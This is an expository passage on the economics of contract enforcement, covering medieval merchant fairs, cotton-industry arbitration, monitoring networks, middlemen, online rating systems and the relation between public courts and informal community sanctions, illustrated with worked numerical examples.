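The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, inspired Milgrom and colleagues' model. Merchants there often showed samples and promised to deliver the rest later. The fairs controlled entry instead of selling information about merchants' records. They admitted only merchants in good standing, so anyone inside either had no conviction for cheating or had paid what he owed. Judges had to keep each award below what attending future fairs was worth to the loser, or he would stay away instead of paying.

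This example is weaker than the model. Milgrom and colleagues themselves say that a merchant caught cheating at the fair went to prison, which a boycott doesn't require. They also suggest that the local lord could have appointed the judges and taxed the deals. Edwards and Ogilvie, who also dispute the account of the Maghribi coalition, argued in a 2012 study of the fairs that public authorities enforced the contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with those rulers' policies.

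Evidence of boycotts elsewhere in medieval Europe is thin too. Masten and Prüfer reviewed the literature and found surprisingly few documents showing that merchants obeyed private judges for fear of ostracism. They accept that a threat that always worked would leave no record, but they also describe some accounts of the law merchant as close to utopian. They cite the legal historian Emily Kadens on the debate over whether the law merchant enforced itself, and on how rulers competed for merchants by offering safe-conducts, trading rights and legal protection. Because rulers were involved in this way, private custom was hard to separate from public power.

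Milgrom and colleagues also concede that their model has one trading centre and doesn't explain how news of a fraud at one fair reached another. They suggest that smaller fairs suffered because a merchant could cheat at one of them and go back to Champagne with his standing intact.

### Ninety cotton firms

The American cotton trade is a better documented case. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) describes how the trade had almost entirely left the public courts for private rules and tribunals, which it had used since the mid-1800s. The Memphis Cotton Exchange had only 90 member firms, no more than the number of people in a small village, but they typically handled about 75 per cent of the American trade and 35 per cent of the world's. The exchange could expel a firm that refused to arbitrate or to accept an arbitration award.

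Merchants and textile mills belonged to separate associations, whose interests often clashed. Neither association required its members to arbitrate with the other side, but most contracts between merchants and mills provided for it. Each association chose one of the two arbitrators, who held no hearings and decided from documents with the parties' names removed. Between 1975 and 1996, arbitrators heard 28 of these cases and never needed a third arbitrator to break a tie.

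The associations sent these opinions to all their members, without the parties' names. The opinions still helped a system that depends on reputation, because together with the trade rules they gave members a common view of what counted as a breach. In the models cheating is a plain fact, but a cotton merchant and a mill may honestly disagree about whether a bale was good enough. Newcomers could learn the rules at a summer course. Anonymity protected the reputation of a firm that had lost an honest dispute and paid, but members wanted names when somebody wouldn't accept a ruling. In 1967 the chairman of a very large cotton company asked for the name of a seller who refused to be bound by an arbitration because his crop had failed.

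Bernstein argues that reputation made the system much stronger, and reports that firms paid awards promptly. But the state was also involved: from 1972, examiners attached to the US Department of Agriculture arbitrated disputes about quality. In 1995 the Memphis exchange set up a tribunal to hear disputes with non-members, and this tribunal could issue subpoenas under federal arbitration law. As in international arbitration, firms may have paid promptly partly to avoid a lawsuit.

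### Local monitors

Ninety firms can monitor one another, but a market with many thousands of traders can't rely on one club. Dixit's 2004 paper models the alternative. Traders again live around a circle, and watching a trade costs more the farther it is from the monitor. A single monitor has to watch many distant trades. Local monitors can each watch their own stretch cheaply, but they must share the names of cheats through a central office, and sharing them costs more in a larger world.

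Total cost rises with the square of the circumference when there is one monitor, but only with the 1.5th power when there is the best number of local monitors. The next table uses invented units in which the two systems cost the same at a circumference of 16.

| Circumference of the trading world | Cost per trade with one monitor | Cost per trade with local monitors | Best number of local monitors |
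|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 40 | 20 |

Local monitoring still gets more expensive as the world grows, but much more slowly. The saving depends on the centre having little to do. The diamond bourses meet this condition because they send one another only the names of dealers who refuse to pay an award. Dixit guesses that there are hundreds of thousands of deals a year and fewer than ten such refusals. He also says that local monitors have to report even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise the centre can't tell whether there was no cheating or a report was lost.

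Dixit's model assumes that the monitors are accurate, but he warns that a real monitor may favour its own side in a dispute with a foreigner. Diamond dealers suspected the panels in Israel and New York of this bias. Dixit suggests letting a foreign observer attend each panel, though he thinks appeals may also be necessary.

Greif describes a different two-tier arrangement in late medieval Europe, which he calls the community responsibility system. People could tell a merchant's town from his dress, speech and choice of inn, but not whether he was honest. If he cheated someone, they held his whole town liable, and the townspeople, who knew him, punished him. People only had to recognise where a man came from, so nobody had to keep a list of foreign cheats.

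### Dealers with more to lose

A buyer who can't judge a distant supplier may still be able to trust a middleman. Lie-Panis, André and Miton argue in *Professionals of trust* that a middleman is easier to trust because he handles more trade, even though he is one more stranger who could cheat. A fisherman who sells a bad fish risks losing his own few customers, while a fish shop that sells one risks losing the trade it does for every boat it buys from. The shop is in the same position as Ann when all ten of her partners would leave her after a single fraud.

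In the model by Lie-Panis and colleagues, buyers pay before they can judge quality, and sellers differ in how patient they are. Good fish costs the seller 0.25 to supply, sells for 1 and is worth 4 to the buyer, so a buyer will risk a purchase only if at least a quarter of sellers are honest. If only 18 per cent of fishermen are patient enough to be honest, nobody buys from them directly. Shops could sell the fish instead, with one shop for every four fishermen. Each shop would keep a quarter of the price and could check the fish for a quarter of that. The shopkeepers would be no more patient than the fishermen, but each would have four times as much future trade at stake. With the spread of patience that the model assumes, about 55 per cent of shops would check their fish, so people would buy from them. If there were as many shops as fishermen, the shops would not help.

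Suppliers pay for this through the commission. Lie-Panis and colleagues find that suppliers earn less through middlemen where direct trade already works, and more where it would have collapsed. Their argument also suggests that fewer middlemen are better, but only because their model leaves out market power. A lone fish shop would have the most to lose by selling bad fish, but it could also keep most of what customers pay.

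The same reasoning applies to websites that bring strangers together. Airbnb could hide bad reviews, but Lie-Panis and colleagues argue that people trust it not to because doing so would put so many future bookings at risk.

### Ratings and files

An online rating serves the same purpose as a letter from Palermo, but every later customer can read it. Wolitzky notes that much research finds such systems effective in practice. They still depend on victims being willing to write honestly, which eBay's system discouraged for years by letting buyers and sellers rate each other. A cheated buyer who complained could expect a bad rating in return. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied eBay deals from 2006 and 2007 and found strong signs of such retaliation. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad.

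In 2008 eBay made its rating system in effect one-sided, so buyers can rate sellers without fearing for their own ratings. This suits a market in which the buyer pays first, because fear of revenge was one of the few reasons Ali and Miller's cheated buyers had to stay silent.

Ratings remained far too positive. Pei cites a 2015 study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, which found that only 0.07 per cent of eBay reviews were negative, although a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied and had complained to customer service. Tadelis also found that sellers bribed and harassed buyers who had left bad reviews. An earlier study by Jeffrey Livingston found that sales depended mostly on a seller's number of good reviews, so a long history of satisfied customers may be informative even when bad reviews are rare.

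Letting traders remove bad entries from their records can do more harm than it seems, because in Pei's model it limits how many times they have reason to deal honestly. A trader who can erase an entry can always keep the record she has, so her prospects never get worse. She will therefore deal honestly only if each honest deal improves them. In the invented trade, honesty costs her 2 today, so it has to raise the value of her future trade by at least 2.2. That value can't exceed 30, which is what she would get by cheating an honest partner every month for ever. She can therefore have reason to deal honestly at most 13 times, however long she stays in the market.

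A complete and accurate record can also mislead if it lists only what each trader did. When Carol withholds her goods from Dan, a known cheat, the entry in her file looks the same as one for fraud. Heller and Mohlin's traders had the same problem when news was patchy.

Wolitzky shows why no penalty can fix this in general. Let F be the future trade that Carol loses through one such entry. If F is less than 2, she will cheat honest partners, and if it is more than 2, she will let Dan take her goods to protect her file, so only F = 2 prevents both. If she could gain 3 by cheating an honest partner and still lost only 2 to a cheat, no value of F would work.

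One scheme that Wolitzky describes solves the problem by showing in the file what both sides did. A person's record stays good if, in every past deal, either both sides were honest or both held back. Carol can then protect herself from Dan without harming her own record. The rule is crude because it also spoils the record of an honest person who was cheated, but it can sustain honest trade among patient people and tolerates small amounts of error.

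The simplest remedy is to let people decline a deal. In Masten and Prüfer's model, either side can do so before any goods change hands, and traders then report that a partner was honest, cheated or didn't trade. If Carol turns Dan down, she loses nothing, and her file shows only that they didn't trade. Because she never has to cheat in self-defence, the penalty for cheating can now be as heavy as traders want. Traders also don't need to penalise her for declining without good reason, since she loses a trade worth 1 when she turns away an honest partner.

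Credit files work this way. They record how a borrower has repaid, and a lender who doesn't like the record declines the loan. Nobody needs to know why he declined. But walking away helps only before a deal begins. A buyer who withholds payment because the goods were rotten may look the same on file as one who never meant to pay. Somebody has to hear both sides to tell them apart, as the cotton arbitrators did.

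### What courts add and what they take away

Public courts can seize a debtor's property or imprison him, and Milgrom and colleagues think this is why such courts replaced private judges. When a court can seize goods, traders don't need to check on one another, so they save the fee for checking, and the saving grows with the volume of trade. On this account, contracts could already be enforced without the state, and public courts made enforcement cheaper.

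Masten and Prüfer doubt that the growing strength of states explains the change. English royal courts already had the power to enforce private agreements in the twelfth century, but a legal treatise of about 1188 says they did not customarily do so. Masten and Prüfer point instead to changes in trade. Courts are suited to valuable deals between people who are far apart, and communities to smaller deals closer to home, because suing is not worthwhile when the legal fees exceed the sum at stake. As larger and safer ships made distant trade more profitable, more deals became worth taking to court.

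The threat of lost trade and the threat of a lawsuit may together protect deals that neither could protect alone. Suppose Ann would gain 2 by cheating Bob. She has ten partners, so losing Bob would cost her 0.9, and only he would punish her. Bob should have gained 1 but would lose 2, so he could sue her for 3. The court finds for a victim only half the time, so Ann would expect to pay 1.5. Neither threat outweighs her gain of 2, but together they would cost her 2.4, so she deals honestly. An unreliable court can therefore be useful to a community, provided that suing costs Bob less than the 1.5 he expects to win.

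But the harm that Masten and Prüfer found courts doing to communities can be large. Suppose that before there was a court, all ten of Ann's trading partners would have shunned her for cheating any one of them, a loss to her of 9. A reliable court now protects nine of them. Because those nine can sue, they will deal with her whatever they hear about her. The tenth does business by word of mouth and has no papers to show a judge. If Ann cheats him, she now loses only his business, worth 0.9, which is less than she gains, so she cheats. Before the court opened, the threat of losing all ten partners protected him.

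Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2006), in *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks*, asked how cheap legal contracts must be before the law has this kind of effect. In their model, each of 1,000 people has a circle of informal partners, and only the threat that a victim will stop dealing with a cheater keeps those partners honest. A larger circle offers better deals but is harder to keep honest. For each trade, a person can choose the best partner in their circle or pay for a legal contract with the best partner anywhere. One of their examples gives these results, with the cost of a contract measured against one side's gain from the best possible deal.

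| Cost of a legal contract | Partners in each person's circle | Share of deals under legal contract |
|---|---|---|
| 8% or more | 56 | 1% or less |
| 6% | 54 | 3% |
| 2% | 13 | 76% |

Until the law becomes very cheap, people hardly use it and their circles barely change. After that, a small further fall in its cost shrinks the circles by more than three-quarters. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that a little-used court may be too expensive, so its disuse needn't mean that a culture rejects law. They also found that cheaper law can leave people worse off, because as circles shrink, people have to pay for contracts on deals they used to make on trust. Their model leaves out gossip, and a community that can also warn its members about cheats should keep relying on trust for longer as law gets cheaper.

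Acemoglu and Wolitzky compared community punishment with punishment by specialised enforcers, such as police or court officers, to find which supports the most cooperation. Punishing offenders is a burden on the enforcers, but in the model they do it because they share in the community's prosperity, and everyone would stop cooperating if they let an offender off.

Suppose an enforcer gains 1 a month from everyone else's honest trade, and these future gains are worth 9 to him today. He will then put up to 9 units of effort into punishing Ann for an offence. If the whole community also stops trading for two months after every offence, his future gains are worth only 7.29, so he will put in at most 7.29 units. Whether the halt in trade helps depends on how much each unit of his effort harms Ann.

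| Harm to Ann per unit of the enforcer's effort | Her loss if only the enforcer punishes her | Her loss if trade also stops for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

If the enforcer is effective, the community deters Ann better by resuming normal trade as soon as he has punished her, because that trade is his reward for punishing her. Acemoglu and Wolitzky put the dividing line at one unit of harm per unit of the enforcer's effort. If he does less harm than that, the best arrangement combines his punishment with the community's, and if the group can shut out a single offender, the community's part is ostracism.

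A group gains by taking one member away from productive work to serve as an enforcer if the group is large, its members are patient or the enforcer is effective. Otherwise, it does better if everyone keeps working. Even the most effective enforcer depends on the community, because he punishes people only under the threat that everyone else will stop cooperating if he doesn't.
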